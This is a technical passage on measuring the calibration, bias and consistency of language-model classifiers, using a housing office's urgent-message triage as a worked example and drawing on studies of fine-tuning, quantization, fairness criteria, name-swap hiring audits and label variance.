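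Laubrock also found that when a prompt stated a different base rate, base models adjusted too little and most post-trained models adjusted too much. Suppose the office tells a model that 50% of today's messages are urgent instead of 20%. The odds of urgency before reading a message rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, so the odds for each message should be four times higher. A message with a 20% chance of being urgent should now have a 50% chance. An office that mentions a busy day in its prompt to a post-trained model may therefore get too many urgent labels.

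Experiments by Yahia and colleagues indicate that the usual kinds of post-training leave stereotype preferences mostly unchanged. They infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. Training aimed at a particular decision can change it considerably, though an improvement on one kind of text may not carry over to another. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it ranked chat messages in reverse.

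### Fine-tuning by the vendor

Some vendors train a general model further before selling it as a classifier. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) measures the effect of this extra training by comparing Nimble-9B, a typed decision model, with the open model it was made from, Qwen3.5-9B. Nimble is Qwen3.5-9B plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the vendor trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. Both models ran with the same prompts, numerical precision and method of reading label probabilities, so only the adapter differed.

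They measured accuracy with Macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of that class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence in its chosen label and how often that label is right.

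The adapter helped with sorting requests to digital assistants. It lowered calibration error by 1.2 percentage points and raised Macro-F1 by 0.7 on the CLINC150 dataset, and lowered calibration error by 4.2 points on HWU64. It made results worse on financial news, where the task is to label sentences positive, negative or neutral. Macro-F1 fell by 12.0 points and calibration error rose by 9.6. The differences on hate speech and question types were too small to distinguish from chance.

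Nimble did worse than its base model on financial news mainly because it mislabelled neutral sentences. Of the 565 neutral sentences in the test set, it labelled 285 positive, compared with 159 for the base model. It labelled only 36% of neutral sentences correctly, down from the base model's 64%, though it did better on positive and negative sentences. Nimble was also overconfident. When it gave a label at least 90% confidence, the label was correct 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the base model.

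Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples reflected a different idea of good news than the test labels did. The labellers took an investor's point of view, and an investor may regard a cheerful announcement as neutral. Nobody outside the company can check this explanation, because the training data are not public.

The comparison also depends on the prompt. Another typed decision model, Tev1-4B, appeared to beat its base model by 10.0 points on financial news when both used Tev1's own prompt format. In two plainer formats, the base model's score rose from 63.5 to 73.1 and 72.2, and Tev1's advantage disappeared. Nimble's loss shrank in plain formats, but only to 6.3 and 8.2 points. When a vendor claims to have improved on a base model, buyers should ask which prompt the vendor gave the base model.

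### A model's implicit prior

A model with no training examples from the office's task still behaves as if some labels were more common than others. Iqbal and colleagues measure this with the implicit prior, which is the model's average probability for each label over a sample of *n* inputs:

*π̂*(*y*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *p*(*y* | *xᵢ*)

If the model is calibrated, this average should match the true share of each label. In the financial news, 59.5% of sentences were neutral, but Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41.0% and Nimble's was 22.7%. In the hate-speech data, 30.9% of posts were hate speech, but the implicit priors of Jev, Nimble and Tev1 ranged from 44% to 58%. Jev's implicit priors were much closer on question types, within 5.2 points of the true share for every class.

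The housing office can calculate the model's implicit prior without labelling anything, by averaging the probability it gives to "urgent" over a month of messages. If the average is 35% but staff find that 20% of a random sample of those messages are urgent, the model has a label bias towards "urgent". Even if the two figures matched, the probabilities for individual messages could still be wrong.

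### When the mix of cases changes

Even a well-calibrated model can become misleading when some labels become more common, a change known as prevalence shift. Suppose 30% of messages are urgent in autumn and 60% are urgent during a cold spell. If urgent messages look the same as before and so do the others, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability of a label:

*p*′(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) × *q*(*y*) / *π*(*y*)

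Here *π* is the old share of the label and *q* is the new one, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The prior odds of urgency have risen by a factor of 3.5, from 0.3/0.7 to 0.6/0.4. A message that the model gives a 20% chance of being urgent now has a 47% chance. To act on every message with at least a 9% chance of being urgent, the office would have to lower its threshold on the model's uncorrected probabilities to just under 3%.

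If the office doesn't know the new share, it can estimate the share with a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM). Software starts from the implicit prior and uses the formula to adjust the label probabilities for the new messages. It averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate of each label's share, then repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Iqbal and colleagues simulated such changes by resampling their test data to 50 different mixes of labels. They compared Jev with a custom classifier, a much smaller language model (DeBERTa-v3-large) fine-tuned on each task's full training set. Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the custom classifier's only on financial news, by 1.7 points. Over 2,000 simulated mixes, the average difference was 0.4 points on financial news and no more than about one point on any task.

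Some cases were much worse than the average. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted about 80% of a model's labels and would send the rest to a person. One change in the mix raised Jev's error rate on accepted hate-speech labels by 22 percentage points.

On average, though, the shift added far fewer errors than were already there. Jev was wrong on 20.5% of the financial sentences it accepted before the shift and 20.9% of those it accepted afterwards. The custom classifier was wrong on 7.9%.

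EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, and had no clear effect on the other three tasks. Labelled examples helped far more. On hate speech, EM alone lowered the error from 27.1 to 25.4 points, while using labelled examples to adjust the probabilities before applying EM lowered it to 7.1.

Starting EM from the true shares in the old data gave worse results than starting it from the model's mistaken shares (the implicit prior). On financial news, Jev's calibration error was 10.7 points with no correction, 8.9 with the implicit prior and 17.2 with the true shares. EM treats any difference between its starting point and the model's average output as a change in the mix of cases, so when it starts from the true shares, it counts the model's permanent label bias as part of that change.

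These simulations changed only how common each label was. A real cold spell would also change the messages themselves, with more about frozen pipes and fewer about blocked gutters, and the correction isn't designed for that.

### When a custom classifier does better

An office that has collected labels for testing might use some of them to train its own classifier. Iqbal and colleagues tested how many labels it would need to beat Jev by fine-tuning DeBERTa, fitting a simple classifier to word counts, or training an adapter for the open model Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives the range of label counts in which each method first clearly beat Jev. "Not reached" means that the method didn't do so even with the full training set, which had between 3,090 and 15,330 examples.

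| Task | Labels to choose from | Jev's Macro-F1 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Word counts | Adapter on Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 500–1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | Not reached | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | Not reached | 500–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests (HWU64) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | Not reached | 500–2,500 |
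| General assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 97.8 | Not reached | Not reached | 500–2,500 |

The adapter's advantage on CLINC150 was only 0.4 points. It disappeared when the researchers chose the method's settings using the same limited set of labels, as a real user would have to.

Custom classifiers needed more labeled examples on tasks with more classes. This may be because each class gets fewer examples from the same total, or because Jev was already very accurate on those tasks, which left less to gain. With 100 labeled examples, DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev on CLINC150, partly because 50 of the 150 classes had no examples. The Qwen adapter was only 2.6 points behind because its base model could already use the label descriptions.

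The two assistant tasks were easier than their number of labels suggests, because for each request every system chose from a group of 18 to 22 labels that always included the right one. In practice, the group has to be chosen first. When the researchers used a simple classifier for this, it picked the wrong group for 6% to 7% of requests. Every available label was wrong for those requests, but the language models still gave their chosen label an average confidence of 70% to 84%.

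The housing office has only two labels and probably a few hundred messages that staff have already classified. The results on the two tasks with three labels suggest that training an adapter would be worth trying, as long as the office tests the adapter on messages left out of training.

### Quantization

A model can change after training through quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. An 8-bit format allows 256 values for each stored number, and a 4-bit format allows only 16. A vendor that hosts a model can quantize it without telling customers, and people who download models often choose a quantized copy because it fits on cheaper hardware.

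Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, 13% to 14% of answers changed when the overall bias score had not changed significantly. Some answers became biased and others stopped being biased, and these changes roughly cancelled out. On a test using longer conversations, where another model judged whether each response was harmful, the figure was 21%.

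Quantization changed 10% to 20% of the answers a model was very uncertain about, depending on the dataset, but less than 2% of confident answers on most datasets.

The effects of quantization also differed between groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. Averaged over all the models, the changes were a 1.1% fall and a 1.6% rise. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Quantization could also change which model looked best, and it moved Qwen 2.5 3B from fifth place to first on the conversation test.

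The 8-bit versions were much closer to the originals. About 2% of their overall bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

Whether quantization appears to reduce bias can depend on how bias is measured. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that strong quantization often moved stereotype scores based on sentence probabilities towards 50%, which looked like an improvement. For one reasoning model based on Llama, the score fell from 72.2% to 61.7% in a 3-bit version. But the quantized models gave lower probabilities to both stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so the researchers concluded that the models had become less certain, not less biased. When models had to write an answer, bias often rose. On BBQ questions that did not contain enough information for an answer, the bias score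 of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.8 to 13.0 in a 3-bit version.

Results on a decision task were less regular. Marcuzzi and colleagues asked models to predict whether people had a high income and compared the shares of men and women who got a "yes". The gap was 6.1 percentage points for the original Llama 3.1 8B. It fell to 0.2 points with one 4-bit method and rose to 13.8 points with the 8-bit version of the same method. With only 200 prompts, the test can't establish that 8-bit versions are less fair in general. It does show that an office can't assume milder compression won't change its decisions, so it needs to test the exact copy it will use.

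## Empirical measures of bias from labelled and matched cases

The housing office can test the exact copy of the model it plans to use. Staff can label a sample of messages and compare their labels with the model's, or they can submit pairs of messages that differ in one feature and see whether the model's label changes.

### Error rates by class and by group

Suppose staff label 1,000 messages from second-language tenants and consider 200 of them urgent. The model marks 168 of those 200 urgent, along with 40 of the other 800. Its recall, the share of urgent messages that it catches, is 168/200, or 0.84. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-urgent messages that it wrongly marks urgent, is 40/800, or 0.05. Its precision, the share of messages marked urgent that are urgent, is 168/208, or 0.81. Low recall means the model misses more emergencies, such as burst pipes, and low precision means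 the repair crew makes more unnecessary visits.

With more than two labels, the user calculates recall, false-positive rate and precision for each class by treating all the other classes as one. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the common classes. If 1% of a bank's messages report a stolen card, a classifier that misses all of them can still be 99% accurate.

The office can repeat these calculations for first-language tenants and compare the two groups. The best-known fairness criteria differ in which numbers they require to match:

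| Criterion | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all messages marked urgent |
| Equal opportunity | Recall |
| Equalized odds | Recall and the false-positive rate |
| Predictive parity | Precision |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity had two serious faults. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups' true rates of qualification differ. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) calls demographic parity a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule", a test familiar to US employers under which every group's selection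 rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the model has the same recall and false-positive rate for both groups, but second-language tenants live in the older blocks and have more emergencies. For every 1,000 messages from each group, the results would be:

| | Second-language tenants | First-language tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 200 | 100 |
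| Urgent messages caught | 168 | 84 |
| False alarms | 40 | 45 |
| Total marked urgent | 208 | 129 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The model satisfies equalized odds but fails the other two tests. It marks 12.9% of first-language tenants' messages urgent and 20.8% of the other group's, a ratio of 0.62, which would also fail the four-fifths rule. Precision is lower for first-language tenants because they send fewer urgent messages and more non-urgent ones, which can cause false alarms.

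Better engineering would not remove the first conflict. If a share *p* of a group's messages are urgent, the model marks a share *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR of the group's messages as urgent, where FPR is the false-positive rate. When two groups have different values of *p* but the same recall and FPR, the model can mark the same share of each group's messages as urgent only if recall equals FPR. As *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, such a classifier isn't useful, because it is just as likely to mark a non-urgent message as urgent as it is an urgent one.

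The conflict with precision follows from an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived from the definitions:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives. Raising precision for first-language tenants to 0.81 without losing recall would require cutting their false-positive rate from 5% to 2.2%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that equal opportunity and predictive parity can coexist, but only with a difference in false-positive rates like this one.

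Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Data from Broward County, Florida, supported both claims. Recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

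*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) suggests that these results mainly reveal conflicts between criteria that are themselves problematic, rather than a fundamental limit on fair classification. A user can choose a criterion by considering the consequences of a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes equal recall, meaning equal rates of missed cases, for a screening test that leads to a second look. For decisions about detention, it proposes equal false-positive rates, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. The housing office's task is closer to screening, so equal recall should take priority.

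The office could equalize recall by setting a lower threshold for one group. It could then treat two tenants differently even though their messages were equally likely to be urgent, and it would have to record which tenants speak English as a second language.

### How many messages the office needs

Suppose staff collect 100 urgent messages from each group, and the model catches 90 from first-language tenants and 78 from second-language tenants. The gap in recall is 12 percentage points. If the two recalls are *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the numbers of urgent messages are *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error of the gap is

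√[*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂] = √(0.0009 + 0.0017) ≈ 0.051

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 2 to 22 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. The office has reasonable evidence that the model misses second-language emergencies more often, but it can't tell whether the gap is small or very large.

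To get an interval of 3 points either side, the office would need 1.96² × (0.09 + 0.1716)/0.03², or about 1,117 urgent messages per group. If 20% of a group's messages are urgent, staff would have to read about 5,600 to find that many, and if 10% are urgent, about 11,200.

Staff who try to save time by reading only the messages the model marked urgent will see none of the emergencies it missed. They can instead read a larger share of the borderline messages than of the obvious ones, as long as they weight each message they read by the number of messages it represents.

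Comparing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If an office compares ten pairs of groups that don't really differ, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40% when the comparisons are independent. The office should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, or require stronger evidence for each.

### Matched pairs

A gap in recall doesn't show what caused it. Second-language tenants might report different faults, write shorter messages or use phrases that the model misreads. Hardt and colleagues show that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics on groups, decisions and correct labels.

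Matched pairs isolate one possible cause of a difference in labels. Staff take a real message, rewrite it in second-language English with the same facts, and submit the two versions in separate requests. They don't have to decide which label is correct, only whether the difference between the versions should affect it. A careless rewrite can drop an important detail, such as a leak being near a light fitting, so a colleague should check that both versions describe the same fault.

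Only pairs with two different labels affect the estimated gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the first-language version gets "urgent", *c* is the number in which only the second-language version does, and *n* is the total number of pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*)

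If the feature makes no difference, this value exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

### Hiring audits by name

Economists have long sent employers identical applications under different names to measure discrimination, and researchers now do the same with language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. One had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Results for five of the models show the range:

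| Model | Release | Only white name got "yes" | Only Black name got "yes" | Gap in favour of white names (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
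| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

Each model judged 24,024 pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, McNemar's statistic is about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Gao and colleagues describe this pattern as a reversal between generations and think changes in post-training may explain it, but their audit includes only one model from the older generation.

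The middle columns show that GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7% of the total. The gap doesn't reflect this because the differences almost cancelled out. These differences don't prove that race affected the answers, because swapping one white name for another might have changed just as many. An audit needs placebo pairs of this kind to separate the effect of race from the effect of changing a name.

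Each job posting appeared in four pairs, which were not independent, so Gao and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole postings. If the housing office writes several versions of the same message, it should likewise keep them together when it calculates an interval.

Audits from 2025 also differed on which groups models favoured. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. In another, Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

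Keita and colleagues' own audit illustrates how much the result depends on what the researcher changes. They made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups, then asked five models to estimate a salary. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

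In a smaller test on 300 résumés, the researchers separated these cues. The name, title and pronouns raised the male estimate significantly in four of eight combinations of a model and an assigned role, such as "recruiter". Where their effect was detectable, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations. Changing all the cues at once comes closer to a real application, but it can't show whether the model responded to a person's gender or to the adjectives.

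Deleting names isn't enough to avoid these effects. Hardt and colleagues note that a system can often predict a removed attribute from other features. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of nine open models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after researchers removed identifying details.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

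An office that finds no significant difference may have tested too few pairs. Suppose it submits 400 pairs, and the model labels only the first-language version "urgent" in nine pairs and only the second-language version in five. The gap is 1 point and McNemar's statistic is 0.64, far below the significance threshold of 3.84. But a 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the data are compatible with a gap the office would want to fix.

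An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The office first chooses a margin ε, the smallest gap that would matter to it. It then runs two one-sided tests. With an estimated gap *d* and a standard error *s*, Yang gives the conditions as

(*d* + ε)/*s* > *z* and (*d* − ε)/*s* < −*z*

For the usual 5% level, *z* is 1.645. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −ε and ε.

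With a margin of 2 points, the model fails on the 400 pairs because the interval extends to 2.5 points. If the office tests 1,600 pairs and finds the same proportions, 36 against 20, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 1.8 points and the model passes. McNemar's statistic is now 4.02, so the difference is also statistically significant. The office then has evidence both that there is a gap and that it is smaller than 2 points.

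The margin has this meaning only if the office chooses it for practical reasons before seeing the results. Some researchers instead report the smallest margin that their data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) defends this practice because it removes an arbitrary choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins, but cautions that they only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence. For the 400 pairs, the smallest margin would be just over 2.5 points, which is useful to know but doesn't make a margin of that size acceptable.

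Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used equivalence tests in an audit of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

On a five-point scale, job applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The researchers had set a margin of 0.090 points, the difference an earlier audit of requests for charitable aid had reported. The 90% interval ended at 0.084, just inside the margin. When models ranked applicants against one another, the first sample was too small to pass the test, and the researchers needed 12,000 more ranked applications to rule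 out a penalty as large as their margin. The rankings for credit and medical care remained inconclusive.

Because the margins came from an earlier study, passing the tests means that the effects were smaller than those already published. An employer can't learn from this how many people would lose an interview. The audit also used only 12 basic applications in each field, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings, which may help explain why the two teams reached different conclusions.

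Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect known bias by adding artificial differences to the medical rankings. The method recovered 0.48 of a difference of 0.50, but it could not distinguish a difference of 0.10 from zero.

In the audit's side test of two reworded instructions, Black names appeared to score about 0.4 points lower than white names. The schedule had attached Black and white names to different applications, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared matching applications. Being listed first raised an applicant's position in the ranking by about a tenth of a rank.

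When four identical applications appeared together under different names, the models always ranked them equal. When the models were later asked about the purpose of such requests, they described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the requests containing a single application. This is a good reason for the housing office to submit the two applications in a pair separately.

### Changing the identity of the labeller

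Matched requests can also test whether an instruction changes classifications it wasn't meant to affect. For example, an office might tell its agent to act as an experienced repair officer or a tenants' representative, without intending to change which messages it classifies as urgent.

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested whether 17 models would label the same comment differently when the prompt told them to answer as a different kind of person, such as a woman or someone who was not a woman. The models labelled 5,000 Bangla social media comments as one of five kinds of harmful speech or as not hateful. The share of labels that changed ranged from 0.86%, for Qwen 2.5 7B with "woman" and "not a woman", to 31.45%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo with "journalist" and "not journalist".

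To attribute such changes to identity, a tester needs to know how often the label changes when the same request runs twice. Even stable labels can be wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B had an F1 score of only about 41% when it labelled comments in the persona of a woman, so many of its stable labels were wrong. Most of the models wrote explanations that closely resembled the human ones even when they chose the wrong label, so reading a few explanations would have been a poor check. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones, which may do better.

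### How errors distort totals

Organisations also use classifiers to count things. The housing office might use the share of messages marked urgent to decide how many people to put on call. With a recall of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a true urgent rate of 5% produces a reported rate of

0.84 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0895

The office would report 8.95%, nearly twice the true share. There are 19 non-urgent messages for every urgent one, so even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. At these error rates, the reported share is too high when fewer than about 24% of messages are urgent and too low when more are.

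Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate)/(recall − false-positive rate)

Here the corrected share is (0.0895 − 0.05)/0.79, or 5%. The correction works only if the office knows both error rates well and they still apply to the new messages. Suppose it estimated the false-positive rate from 200 non-urgent messages, of which the model marked ten urgent. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 8%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 8.5% down to 1.3%.

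Error rates that differ between groups can create an apparent difference where none exists. For example, 20% of messages from each of two groups are urgent, and the model wrongly labels 5% of the non-urgent messages in each group as urgent. If recall is 0.90 for one group and 0.78 for the other, the model labels 22.0% of the first group's messages as urgent and 19.6% of the second's. The office has to correct each group's total with that group's own error rates.

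Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who uses a model's labels to estimate something should also collect correct labels for a random validation sample. They tested this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had already labelled by topic. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o label the same bills with twelve prompts, then estimated how a bill's topic was related to facts such as its sponsor's party.

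Accuracy hardly varied between prompts for the same model, but the estimated relationships varied a lot. In repeated samples of 5,000 bills, 95% confidence intervals based on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels contained the right answer only 82% of the time in the median case, and 38% of the time in one of the worst cases. The researchers then used human labels for 250 of the 5,000 bills to estimate how the model's errors distorted the result, and corrected for the distortion. After this correction, the intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time, and the estimates were more accurate than those from the 250 human labels alone.

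To estimate a simple share, the same method subtracts the model's average error in the validation sample from the model's overall share. Suppose the model marks 8.95% of 5,000 messages urgent, and staff label a random 250 of them. If the model marked 23 of the 250 urgent and staff marked 13, the model overstated the share in the sample by 10/250, or 4 percentage points. The corrected share is 4.95%.

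This correction is not always worth making. With the error rates above and a true share of 5%, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the staff's 250 labels alone. If 20% of messages were urgent, the margin would be 3.5 points with the correction and 5.0 with the staff's labels alone. Ludwig and colleagues show that, in general, the correction helps only if the model's errors vary less than the quantity it measures.

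### When the model gives no label

Accuracy scores often leave out cases where the model refuses to answer or replies "Unknown". *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) examines what happens to those cases when researchers use models to infer race from names. The study tested three language models and several traditional tools on about 20,000 voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file records self-reported race.

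Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy of any tool, 89.3%, but only because it left about half of the voters unlabelled. On the voters Haiku did label, pyethnicity, a smaller neural network trained on voter files, was right 90.0% of the time. When the researchers let pyethnicity skip the half of the voters it was least confident about, its accuracy was 94.1%.

Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of white voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Among the Black voters it labelled, it was right 67.2% of the time, but it correctly identified only 16.8% of all Black voters. Outright refusals made up about two-fifths of the missing labels, and most of the rest were "Unknown", an answer the prompt allowed.

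Missing labels distorted the conclusions a researcher would draw. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels put the difference at 10.3 years. Pipal and colleagues calculated what the difference would have been if every label Haiku gave had been correct, and attributed 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error to which voters it had left unlabelled. Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately for older Black voters, so a correction that uses one set of error rates for each racial group can't remove the error.

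Filling the gaps in Haiku's labels with labels from pyethnicity almost eliminated the error in the age difference but worsened the estimate for Democratic registration. The real difference in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 52.9 percentage points. The estimate from Haiku's labels alone was 19.1 points too low, and the estimate from the combined labels was 26.2 points too low.

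The housing office should include messages the model leaves unlabelled when it calculates recall. Suppose the model leaves 10 of 100 urgent first-language messages and 30 of 100 urgent second-language messages unlabelled, and catches 90% of the rest in both groups. If the office ignores the unlabelled messages, recall is 90% for both groups. But if those messages go into the weekly queue, the model catches only 81 of the 100 urgent first-language messages and 63 of the 100 urgent second-language messages. Sending every unlabelled message directly to staff would avoid that harm, though the office would need enough staff to read them.

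### When the human labels are biased

The people who supply the correct labels may be biased too, which is a possible objection to every measure that uses those labels. Majority votes don't remove the problem. In the Bangla study, three graduate students voted on each label, choosing among overlapping categories such as "offensive" and "harmful". A two-to-one vote produces a single correct answer and discards the disagreement. In Pipal and colleagues' study, two people coded the race of political scientists from public profiles and agreed on 86.7% of the cases they could classify. Even when they agreed, they were recording how someone appeared to them, which may differ from how that person identifies.

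The damage from labelling errors depends on whether staff and the model make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the model catches 78 of 100 urgent messages from second-language tenants. If staff also overlook 12 of the 22 it misses, they record only 88 urgent messages. The model's measured recall is then 78/88, or 89%, and the measured gap with first-language tenants shrinks from 12 points to about 1. If staff had overlooked 12 messages at random, measured recall would have stayed close to 78%. Shared errors are more worrying because awkward phrasing could mislead both a tired member of staff and the model.

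Ludwig and colleagues' correction doesn't help here because it adjusts the model's results towards those of an existing human procedure, including any bias in that procedure.

Matched pairs are less vulnerable to the staff's labelling habits, since they don't need a correct label. If the model marks only the first-language version of a fault urgent, the difference is visible however staff would have labelled the two messages. But matched pairs won't reveal a kind of emergency that the model misses for everyone, so the office still needs some reliable labels. It could ask a colleague to rewrite a sample of second-language messages in plain English before other staff label them, then compare those labels with the ones for the originals. It could also check a random sample of "not urgent" messages against what the repair crew found.

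## Empirical measures of variance from repeated and altered requests

A model may label two versions of a message differently because of the tenant's English, or because it often changes its answer anyway. To find out which, the office can send the same messages again with an identical request, reworded instructions, the labels in a different order, or a new version of the model. It needs separate results for these four tests because the problems they detect have different remedies. For example, shuffling the labels won't help if the model gives different answers to identical requests, and a model that favours whichever label comes first will still do so if the office keeps using the same version.

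### Measuring changes in individual answers

Same-label agreement is the share of cases that get the same label in every request. The flip rate is the share of cases whose label differs between two requests. The office can calculate both without knowing which labels are correct.

Retention does require correct labels. It is the share of initially correct cases that stay correct in every presentation. If *C*ₛ is the set of cases that the model labels correctly in presentation *s*, retention after *t* presentations is

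*R*ₜ = |*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₜ| / |*C*₁|

Suppose the model labels 80 of 100 messages correctly when the prompt lists "urgent" first. When "urgent" comes second, the model gets 10 of those 80 wrong but corrects 10 of its 20 earlier mistakes. Accuracy is 80% both times, although 20% of the labels have flipped and retention is only 70/80, or 87.5%. For *N* cases and two presentations,

change in accuracy = (gained − lost)/*N*

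flip rate = (gained + lost + switched)/*N*

where "switched" counts cases that moved from one wrong label to another. Opposite flips cancel in the first formula and add up in the second.

Agreement and retention fall or stay the same as the number of requests grows. If a model gives every message its usual label 90% of the time, the labels from two requests agree on 82% of messages, and the labels from eight requests all agree on 43%. Both measures are therefore hard to interpret without the number of requests.

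### Why identical requests get different answers

The most familiar cause of this variance is sampling. At a temperature above zero, software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored the same restaurant review 100 times on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The score was 0.4 in 63 runs but ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. A business that counted 0.5 or more as positive would have classified the review as positive in 23 runs and negative in 77.

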